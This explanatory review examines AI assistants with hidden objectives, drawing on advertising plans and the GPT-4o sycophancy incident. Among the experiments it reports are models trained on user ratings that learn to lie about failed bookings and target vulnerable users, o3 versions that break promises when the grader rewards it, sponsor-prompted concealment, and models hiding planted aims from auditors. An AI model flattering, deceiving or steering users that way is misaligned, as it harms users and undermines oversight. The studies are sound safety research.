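*A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (Google, 2026) describes tests of ads in AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. When AI Mode lists recommendations, such as the best language apps for a trip, the list can include a paid entry labeled "Sponsored." Google's Gemini model also writes an explanation of the product as part of the ad. Google calls this explanation independent, although Google sells the ad. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that in October Google changed its privacy policy so that information from a user's connected Gmail, Photos and Drive can shape the ads she sees in AI Mode.

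Google's separate Gemini app may also get ads. In January 2026 the head of Google DeepMind said there were no plans for ads in it, but a senior Google executive later told *Wired* that the company was "not ruling them out", according to Search Engine Land's *Google leaves door open to ads in Gemini*. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026), published on 5 December, describes a DeepMind job advertisement that points to ads based on users' conversations. Anthropic, by contrast, has used Super Bowl commercials to promote Claude as an assistant without ads.

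Labelled advertising alone does not make an assistant a compromised advisor. Experiments have shown that a chatbot can steer buyers when instructed to, so much depends on whether companies keep their promises. Subscribers to ChatGPT's more expensive plans see no ads, so outside researchers could look for answers that favour advertisers on a free account but not on one of those plans. They would have to make sure both accounts used the same model, and they would miss any slant that OpenAI had built into every plan.

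### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In the best-documented case of faulty training, nobody intended to steer users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that the company rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

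OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding replies that score well on several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A man asks whether to quit his job and open a restaurant. A candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 4 from users, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If user approval counts for 25% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, 7.0 to 6.75. If it counts for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.9 to 6.8. This small change in weighting makes training reward the flattering reply, though nobody has decided that the model should flatter people.

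OpenAI blames the buttons only in part. It had also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and says each change had looked beneficial on its own. It published this explanation within a week of the withdrawal and called it an early assessment, so the causes are the company's best guess rather than the result of a controlled test.

The update passed OpenAI's checks because none of its pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it had learned to please them. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, a signal that had helped to cause the problem. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well. It later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

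Users complained soon after the release, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded from its monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Many of them could have received bad advice in that time, but nobody has reported how many acted on it.

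Many ordinary users noticed this failure, helped by being able to compare the assistant with the one they had used the week before. Users won't always have that comparison, and anyone who opened ChatGPT for the first time that weekend didn't have it. The users in the trial had liked the model, which suggests that someone who has just been told her plan is brilliant is poorly placed to spot the problem. Milder flattery is even harder to notice, and Anthropic's count of conversations with its own chatbot shows that it still occurs.

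OpenAI says it now tests for sycophancy before a launch and will hold back a model over its behaviour even when its metrics are good. It also says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

### Which cases come to light

The steering of Grok and GPT-4o was crude and lasted for hours or days, but these cases may not be typical, because crude steering is the kind that users discover. The planted memories were less obvious, and they were found because a company with access to a huge volume of email searched for them.

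Suppose observers discover nine in ten blatant cases of steering but only one in twenty quiet ones. A public record of nine blatant cases and one quiet case would then come from ten blatant cases and twenty quiet ones. Quiet cases would make up two-thirds of the total but only a tenth of the record. The real discovery rates are unknown, so nobody can correct the record in this way.

Recorded cases can also be exaggerated. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, says that Microsoft's study implicated more than 50 companies, but Microsoft had found 50 prompts from 31 companies. The entry also treats the harm as having already happened, though Microsoft had documented only attempts. A measure of the danger based on such entries will include some harms that nobody has shown and miss any case in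 which the advice sounded reasonable and the user never found out. To study steering that users don't notice, researchers mostly have to set it up themselves and see whether models go along with it.

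## Tests on models: whether an advisor acquires or obeys aims its user does not share

In laboratory tests, language models have learned to manipulate users who reward it, and most commercial models recommended a more expensive product when a company's instructions encouraged this. No human users received advice in these studies. The studies can show that a behaviour is possible and what produces it, but not how often it occurs in the assistants people use every day.

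### Training on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a model directly on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each batch of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model to make its best-rated replies more likely and its worst-rated ones less likely. They repeated this with new conversations from the adjusted model until the ratings stopped rising.

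In some conversations, the simulated user told a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs. In others, the user asked for help booking a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. The chatbot almost always behaved well before the training, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. Users tended to give it lower ratings when it admitted an error, and they could not see when a reported success was false, so it got higher ratings for lying.

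At first, every simulated user rewarded bad advice. That is plausible for the bookings, since no user could see the error, but not for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. The researchers therefore reran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. Background notes suggested that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This scored best because encouraging everyone would have lost the approval of the other 98%. The model did the same when the notes did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

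This kind of targeting is hard to detect from averages. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model could give harmful advice to all of them and 98% of its conversations would still look fine. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the models trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

Two attempted remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the models' scores on those standard tests but did little to stop the harmful advice. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking conversations, though, the model stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. This could be harder to detect, because a user would eventually discover a missing ticket but might never suspect that her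 assistant had discouraged the trip to avoid admitting an error.

### Siding with the grader

Much of today's training uses reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This can teach a model to do what users want or to do whatever the grader scores highly, and the model's behaviour looks the same in both cases as long as the grader rewards what users want.

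Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and other documents about what the grader rewards and what somebody else prefers. For example, they trained one copy of a model on documents in which the grader wants double quotation marks in computer code and users want single ones, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. If the copy told that the grader wants double quotation marks uses them more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader.

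The researchers avoided stating the grader's preference in the prompt because models can recognise that as a test. In one hand-picked transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

The team applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader more strongly when its wishes conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership. This increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Behavior changed much less when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, so the training had not simply made the model more responsive to everyone's wishes.

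In another test, this one of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. Some copies had learned from the documents that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke its promise when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
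|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any of the documents. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty, even though it also learned that its developer's leaders preferred a finished task. An advisor like this would be honest only while it expected honesty to score well. Sobel's enemy is similar, although the experiment doesn't show that o3 was planning a later betrayal.

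The versions tested were not the o3 that the public used, and the tasks involved code, not advice. Højmark and colleagues also warn that a model may follow the grader on one kind of task and not on another. Their result is therefore a reason to run the same test on advice about money and health, but it does not predict what the test would find.

### Narrow training with wide effects

Training an advisor on a narrow task can also make it behave badly in unrelated areas. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, call this effect emergent misalignment and first reported it in February 2025. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training, known as fine-tuning, on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then sometimes recommended illegal acts or declared that AI should enslave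 humans, in conversations unrelated to programming. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code. Nor did it appear when users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code, say for a class on security, so that supplying it no longer betrayed them. The researchers therefore suspect that the model learns from the apparent intent behind the examples as well as their content.

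Training on bad advice has the same effect as training on bad code. Betley and colleagues cite experiments by Edward Turner and others in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports recommendations produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on a separate honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

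*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared the effects of fine-tuning models on obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers in fields including health, law and personal finance. Both caused broad misalignment, and the subtle errors caused slightly more. This is worrying for a company that fine-tunes an advisor on old customer conversations, because its staff are most likely to miss subtle errors.

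Betley and colleagues report that in one set of experiments, the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller models trained on equal parts ordinary conversation and harmful advice about medicine, money or sport. Only one of the six showed significant misalignment on unrelated questions, at 18%. A company with a few bad answers in its training data probably has little to fear from this effect, at least as standard tests measure it.

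The standard tests may miss some of the damage. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined several remedies, including diluting the bad data and retraining the model on good conversations afterwards. The treated models could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when triggered by something in the conversation. Betley and colleagues likewise found more misaligned answers when a question was formatted like the training examples. A model trained on diluted data might therefore answer general questions well but still go wrong on questions like those in its training, which for a financial advisor are the ones users ask most.

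Emergent misalignment differs from a hidden objective. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and without a goal, and many of the answers would alarm anyone who read them. They also caution that their test questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, may not predict practical harm. The more mundane danger for a trusting user is that training meant to change how an assistant handles one subject can make its advice worse on others, and nobody may think to check those.

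### Obeying the provider

A provider that wants to steer users can add a sentence to the system prompt instead of retraining the model. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 models respond to such a prompt. Each model acted as a booking assistant for a travel company that earned commission from certain airlines. The prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not order it to. The user then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or one from another airline. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much.

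Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of users whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poorer.

In a second experiment, the user had already chosen an unsponsored flight and asked the assistant to book it. Every model sometimes brought up the sponsored alternative. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average, and they concealed the price 21% of the time. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about either flight's price, duration or stops, so checking what the assistant said would not have alerted a user to what it left out.

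The defence that the models were only doing their job, like a travel agent on commission, is weaker in a third experiment, where a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice. The prompt told the models to promote payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models compared recommended the lenders more than 60% of the time. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did, so a model can receive such an instruction and still decline to push a harmful product.

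Instructions to be loyal did not always work either. When the researchers told the models to act only in the customer's interest, most recommended the sponsored flight less often. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. A provider would therefore have to test whether telling its assistant to put users first has that effect.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models, including ten open models that Wu and colleagues had not tested. The ten recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. They promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials, and two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their trials. So the main finding does not depend on one laboratory or one set of models.

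The exact percentages are much less reliable. Another language model graded the answers, and Maier and colleagues found that small choices in the grading software could change the results greatly. In their first attempt, the grader often ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original work implied about 65%. Another early version included the models' private reasoning in the text to be graded. The grader treated the word "sponsoring" there as evidence that the user had been told, which cut the measured rate of concealment to 3%. The same model can also change over time. GPT-4o recommended the sponsored flight 45% of the time in the repeat, against about 71% implied by the original results.

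Maier and colleagues also found an effective defence. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table before any recommendation, the rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% in the ten open models and from 53% to zero in the two OpenAI models. Anyone shopping for flights can ask for such a table. But in this test the assistant had both flights in front of it, and they differed mainly in price. A table won't help if the assistant leaves a cheaper fund out of it, and someone desperate for money may not know what to compare a payday loan with.

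### How much the artificial settings matter

One fair objection is that researchers built these situations to produce bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues used simulated users, and they concede that one of their settings, in which people who take harmful advice enjoy the results, is unrealistic. Højmark and colleagues studied a model without the safety training that companies normally add. Emergent misalignment has mostly appeared in models trained on large amounts of bad advice written by other models, and no sensible company would deliberately train on such data.

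Williams and colleagues reply that their argument depends on only a small minority of real users rewarding harmful answers. That is easy to believe, and evidence from real conversations suggests that people sometimes approve of exchanges that weaken their control over their own decisions. The withdrawn GPT-4o update also supports their finding that training on user ratings can go wrong. It does not support their more disturbing finding that models can learn to target vulnerable users, because OpenAI did not report that the model had done this.

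Artificial settings can also understate a risk. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of only one or two exchanges, because their method became unstable over longer ones, but a personal advisor may talk to the same person for months and remember what they respond to.

The objection is weakest against the sponsorship tests, which used unmodified commercial models and a prompt that any travel site could write. The tests don't show whether providers give such instructions. OpenAI says it keeps advertising out of ChatGPT's answers.

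In general, the objection is a good reason not to read the percentages as rates in daily life, but a weak reason to doubt that the behaviour can occur. The real rate depends on how often companies train or instruct assistants in these ways, how often this produces the behaviour, and how often the result gets past the companies' checks. The experiments mostly address the second question. Company records could help answer the first, and searches for hidden aims in models help answer the third.

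### Searching a model for a hidden objective

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this aim. They then asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. Those three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data. The fourth team failed. It could only send the model messages and read the replies, which is roughly a user's position.

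Four teams and one model are too few to show how much each kind of access helps. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to confess. Some flattered the user, some tried to make her emotionally attached, and some quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

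With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which fed the model many fragments of raw text outside the usual conversation format and collected the continuations. Tools for examining the model's internal workings helped with some models but did less well overall. On the models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool did much better than ordinary chat.

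It is encouraging for users that chat alone reliably exposed flattery, self-promotion and attempts to create an emotional bond, because these showed up in ordinary replies. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also a fairly small model, and a more capable one might find more. But it knew there was something to find and spent the whole conversation looking for it, which someone asking about her pension would not do. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than ones that arise naturally in training.

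Behaviour aimed at particular people was much harder to find by chatting. One kind of model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally, and the investigator rarely discovered this through chat alone. It succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts on two such models when it had a tool that made them write the user's side of the conversation. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which showed the investigator where to look. Consumer chat apps do not normally offer such a tool, and a user outside the favoured group could talk to the model for years without seeing anything unusual.

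## Experiments with people whose advisor had a hidden objective

When researchers secretly instruct a chatbot to promote one option, typically about 30 more people in every 100 favour that option or make a worse choice, and most of them don't notice the steering. Unlike tests on models alone, these experiments show how people respond to steered advice. In each one, the researchers wrote the hidden objective into the chatbot's instructions, as a provider could, so the results apply most directly to steering by a provider. However, a user would see much the same conversation if an outsider had planted the instruction.

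### Choosing a book with a sponsored assistant

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and let each pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. The software chose a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the rest. Some people used an ordinary search page that put sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

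With the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, close to the 20% expected by chance. One version of the chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally, and 26.8% of its users chose a sponsored book. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, the share rose to 61.2%. All five models were about equally persuasive.

The neutral chatbot is the best comparison because both groups used the same interface and only the instruction differed. By that comparison, the instruction led about 34 in every 100 people to choose a sponsored book instead of a different one.

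The chatbots rarely made anything up. They wrote 67 more words on average about a sponsored book than about its rivals, praised it warmly, and often tied it to something the person had said. They gave the rivals caveats or a flat summary. Sponsored books did best in conversations where the chatbot talked down or neglected the alternatives. This is only a correlation, since the chatbots chose their own tactics. But it fits what Wu and colleagues found with flight-booking assistants, which steered customers without making false statements about the flights.

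Salvi and colleagues also tested an open version and a secretive one. In the open version, they warned people that the chatbot would promote some products, and they marked those books "Sponsored". They had predicted that this would protect people, but 55.5% still chose a sponsored book. That was 5.7 points lower than in the unlabelled version, a difference that could be due to chance. Given the margin of error, the true effect could be anything from a one-point rise to a drop of about 12 points, so labels may well help a little. The researchers ran the open version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, which makes the comparison slightly weaker.

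In the secretive version, the chatbot had instructions to hide that it was persuading people. It promoted sponsored books less strongly, writing only 29 extra words about them, and 40.7% of people chose one. That was about 14 more people in 100 than with the neutral chatbot. Without the instruction to hide persuasion, the increase was 34 in 100, so secrecy removed more than half of the effect. A provider worried about exposure might still accept the smaller effect, especially if its assistant makes hundreds of recommendations to the same person.

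After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no reliable difference between the groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in each group that had talked to a persuading chatbot. If 35% had kept their book at first, about one in seven of them gave it up.

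Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had created real conviction. They may be right, but a sponsored book was as likely as any other to be a good read, so someone who now wanted to read it had little reason to give it up. About two-thirds of participants preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue where the average price was $7.40, which suggests that few of them cared much which book they got. People might abandon a choice more readily if they learned that it had harmed them, although they often keep a belief after learning that its source was unreliable.

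### A fund that is worse whatever the market does

It is hard to say whether someone who chose a sponsored novel made a mistake. Greubel and colleagues avoided this problem by having people choose between two funds, one of which was certain to leave them with less money.

Each investor received 100 units of play money, worth 25 pence, in each of six rounds. She first decided how much to put into an index fund every round, and the rest went into a savings account that paid no interest. She then chose between two funds that tracked the same imaginary index. One charged 2 units per purchase plus 9% of the final value, and the other charged 6 units per purchase plus 3% of the final value.

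Suppose she invests 45 units a round. After both fees, and before any growth, each round's money is worth

- (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units in the first fund
- (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 units in the second fund

The index then multiplies both figures by the same amount, so the first fund leaves her with more money whether the market rises or falls, regardless of her appetite for risk. Economists call the second fund a dominated choice. If she invests 100 units a round, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2, and the first fund becomes the dominated one. The better fund changes at just under 67 units, so she needs to do some arithmetic or get help to pick it.

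The help came from a chatbot running on GPT-5 mini, which had been given the amount she was investing and the fees for both funds. When the researchers separately asked the model for the better fund, it answered correctly 99% of the time. In the experiment, a random draw decided which fund the chatbot had to promote, and the researchers did not tell investors about this instruction. With no advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund.

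| Source of advice | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted it | Chose the better fund when the advisor promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with a neutral introduction | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot introduced as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on its instruction. The researchers had given it no persuasion techniques.

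The researchers told investors that another participant, playing the bank, would earn a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. They expected this to make people warier of the bank's chatbot, but investors followed it just as readily. However, the researchers did not say which fund earned the bonus. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a client can correct for a salesman's bias because she knows its direction. An investor who suspected the bank did not know which way to correct, and could only work out the fees herself. The result shows that a vague disclosure is of little use, but it is weaker evidence about a disclosure that names the favoured product.

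Human advisors were less persuasive in both directions, even though they earned £2.50 if the investor picked their fund. Most were ordinary participants, some of whom may have struggled with the fees themselves. When 200 people who said they worked as financial advisors gave the advice instead, the gap shrank but remained.

The chatbot and the human advisors used similar arguments and made clear recommendations about equally often. The chatbot's replies were longer. GPT-5 mini also rated its conversations much more persuasive, and this difference accounted for a considerable part of the chatbot's advantage. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, so it may have favoured its own style.

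This experiment also gives good evidence that following an advisor can help people. Working alone, about 36 investors in 100 picked the worse fund, and a chatbot that promoted the better one cut this to about 13. Suppose a chatbot promotes the better fund with probability p and investors don't know when it does so. The share who choose well is then

34.4% + 52.8% × p

This is higher than 63.7% whenever p is above about 0.55. By this measure, investors as a group would gain from having the chatbot even if it worked against them four times in ten. But the calculation counts every mistake equally, so this conclusion would not hold for an advisor that, like Sobel's enemy, waits for a large decision before misleading the user.

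Participants in the experiment lost little money by choosing the worse fund. If the index grew at its average rate, an investor who put in 45 units a round lost about 4 pence, and one who put in 100 lost about 6 pence. Greubel and colleagues point out that small differences in real funds' fees compound into large losses over 30 years or more. With that much at stake, people might work through the fees more carefully than they did in this experiment, where they had little reason to.

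### Preferences and beliefs about everyday problems

People also ask assistants about matters where nobody is obviously selling anything, such as a quarrel with a friend. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which assistants with hidden objectives drew people towards harmful options in both financial and emotional decisions. Its 233 participants each worked through three imaginary situations, such as choosing a fitness tracker or coping with criticism at work. Each situation had four options, one of which was best for the person in the story.

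Participants rated the options, talked to a chatbot for at least ten turns, and rated them again. All the chatbots used GPT-4o and had some information about the participant's personality. One tried to help. Another had secret instructions to promote a specific harmful option, such as a cheap tracker with signs of an online scam. A third had the same instructions and a list of psychological tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

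In the financial situations, people's preferences got worse 61.4% of the time with the secretly instructed chatbot, compared with 28.3% with the helpful one. In the emotional situations, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. A preference counted as worse if someone switched from the best option to a harmful one, or from one harmful option to another. More than a quarter of purchasing preferences got worse even with the helpful chatbot, which suggests that people didn't hold them strongly, as one might expect with imaginary purchases.

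The list of tactics made no clear difference. With the list, preferences got worse 59.6% of the time in the financial situations and 41.5% of the time in the emotional ones. A provider or fraudster with access to an assistant's instructions may therefore not need to know how to manipulate people, because a capable model can come up with its own methods.

Most people who talked to a manipulative chatbot called it helpful. In the emotional situations, 86.5% of people called the chatbot with secret instructions helpful, compared with 87.2% for the one that was trying to help and 75.6% for the one with the list of tactics. Each group had only about 40 people, so small differences mean little. Still, a company could clearly receive good ratings from users its assistant was misleading.

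Shen and colleagues studied beliefs instead of choices, using a design that later researchers reused to test live warnings. The 1,035 participants, from the United States and Britain, each picked a practical question about a topic such as money, health or relationships. They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, had five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o, and rated the statement again. Each harmful hidden objective was paired with a beneficial one. For example, one chatbot might steer people towards sponsored products, while its counterpart pointed out cheaper ones.

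Across all hidden objectives, people's beliefs shifted an average of 5.83 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing, compared with 1.44 points when it had no hidden objective. This effect is small relative to the standard deviation of individual shifts, which was about 22 points. But people whose chatbot had a harmful objective moved about 10 points towards it, while those whose chatbot had a beneficial one hardly moved or moved slightly away. Using a questionnaire about the user to tailor the conversation increased the shift towards harmful objectives only from 9.7 points to 10.4.

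The 10-point figure is more useful than the overall average, which is also hard to reconcile with the results for each group. If the four groups with hidden objectives were the same size, their average shift would be about 4.2 points. It would be about 5.8 if the beneficial groups' shifts counted with the opposite sign, which may be how the researchers calculated the overall average.

Shen and colleagues suggest that harmful objectives shifted people's views more than helpful ones because people initially resisted the harmful views, so they had further to move. Someone who already rates "I should talk to my friends about this" at 95 can raise that rating by only 5 points. This explanation is probably right, so the larger shifts don't show that chatbots are better at harmful persuasion than at the helpful kind.

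Greubel and colleagues' results support this explanation. Without any promotion, 36% of investors would have chosen the worse fund, and promoting the better fund cut that number by about two-thirds. Promoting the worse fund cut the 64% who would have chosen well by a little under half. The harmful instruction changed more choices in total, but the helpful one changed a larger share of the choices it could have changed.

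### Results from one subject may not carry over to another

The largest of these projects tested whether manipulation works equally well in public policy, finance and health. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises its nine studies, which Google DeepMind ran with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants used no AI, some talked to a model that steered them without being explicitly told to manipulate, and others talked to a model that was explicitly told to. The finance studies used simulated investments, and the health studies measured which dietary supplements people preferred.

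The model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, and it used manipulative tactics most when the researchers explicitly told it to. It was least effective on health, and its success on one topic did not predict its success on another. A result about books is therefore a poor guide to how an assistant might mislead people about pensions.

The health finding is only partly reassuring, because picking a supplement is very different from deciding whether tightness in the chest needs a doctor, when a person may be frightened and want to hear that nothing is wrong. King also warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google has an interest in how its own models perform in such tests, but it has published the materials so that others can repeat the tests.

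Earlier shopping experiments found effects in the same direction as the newer ones. Greubel and colleagues cite work by Werner and others (2024) and by Zac and Gal (2025) in which conversational AI shifted people's preferences and spending. Salvi and colleagues note that the early experiments used simple two-way choices or constrained laboratory settings, so they built a shop with thousands of products.

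### Why the effects range from small to large

The table sets the main results side by side. For Shen and colleagues, it gives the result for harmful objectives.

| Experiment | What the researchers measured | Comparison group | Advisor with a hidden objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, open persuasion | Chose a sponsored book | 26.8% with a neutral chatbot | 61.2% |
| Salvi and colleagues, secretive persuasion | Chose a sponsored book | 26.8% with a neutral chatbot | 40.7% |
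| Greubel and colleagues | Chose the worse fund | 36.3% with no advice | 65.6% |
| Experiment with 233 people, financial | Preference got worse | 28.3% with a helpful chatbot | 61.4% |
| Experiment with 233 people, emotional | Preference got worse | 12.8% with a helpful chatbot | 42.3% |
| Shen and colleagues | Average belief shift on a 100-point scale | 1.4 points with no hidden objective | About 10 points |

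Apart from the secretive bookseller, the advisors changed choices or preferences by 29 to 34 percentage points. That range is surprisingly narrow for such different tasks, and some of the agreement is probably luck. Shen and colleagues' result looks much smaller, but it measures how far the average belief moved, while the other studies measure how many people ended up with a different choice or preference.

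A small change in belief can change many decisions when people are close to acting. Suppose people buy a product if they rate it above 50, and their ratings follow a bell curve with an average of 45 and a standard deviation of 20. About 40% of them buy it. If a chatbot raises everyone's rating by 10 points, about 60% do. But if the average starts at 20, the same increase raises the share of buyers only from about 7% to 16%. The 10 points Shen and colleagues found could therefore have a minor or major effect, depending on the decision.

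This also explains much of the influence of prior opinions. Nobody starts an experiment with a firm view about two imaginary index funds, and few people have firm views about a novel they have never heard of. They are all close to the point of acting, so a little persuasion has a large effect. A person who has banked with the same company for thirty years, or who has strong views about medicine, starts much further from that point. An advisor trying to steer her would have more success on questions she had never thought about, which people often take to an assistant.

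The measured harm from a manipulative advisor depends on the comparison group. In the experiment with 233 people, the helpful chatbot raised the average rating of the best financial option by 1.0 point on a ten-point scale, and the manipulative one lowered it by 0.6. More than half of the 1.6-point gap between them therefore reflects the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of manipulation. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment with investors, 29 fewer people in 100 chose well with the chatbot that promoted the worse fund than with no advice, and 53 fewer than with the same chatbot promoting the better fund.

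For someone deciding whether to use an advisor at all, the relevant comparison is with no advice. For someone who already has a good advisor, the comparison with honest advice is more relevant, because if the advisor were hijacked, she would lose its help as well as being misled. For her, many experiments understate the harm a compromised advisor could do.

The low stakes make the results harder to apply to real life. By choosing wrongly, these people stood to lose a few pence, or a book they might not have read. Higher stakes could make people think harder or seek a second opinion, but could also make them more anxious to have someone else decide. The experiments give little evidence on which effect is stronger.

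Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look up the books online and barred them from using other AI tools. This was sensible because they wanted to measure one chatbot's influence, but it means participants behaved like fully trusting users partly because the rules required it. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, investors could have worked out from the fees which fund was better, yet about two-thirds of those whose chatbot promoted the worse fund chose it. Their result is therefore better evidence that people will follow bad advice even when they could have caught it.

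### How often people noticed

Salvi and colleagues asked everyone afterwards whether the system had steered them and, if so, towards which books. Only 22.3% of those who had talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any steering, and most of them correctly named sponsored books. The researchers then scored each person by the percentage of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who reported no steering. The average score for this group was 17.9%. When the chatbot hid its intentions, 14.6% of people reported steering, and the average score was 9.5%.

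Such questions may miss some people who noticed. The score was only 35.1% even in the version with a warning and visible "Sponsored" labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that some people read the labels but did not connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Others might have understood that the chatbot was promoting a book but thought this too ordinary to call bias.

Whether a user feels steered is also weak evidence of whether her advisor is steering her. The published scores imply that about 10% of people reported steering by the chatbot that put sponsored books first but described all the books neutrally. If a user thinks she is equally likely to have this chatbot or the secretive one, feeling steered should raise her estimate that she has the secretive one from 50% to about 60%, and not feeling steered should lower it only to about 49%.

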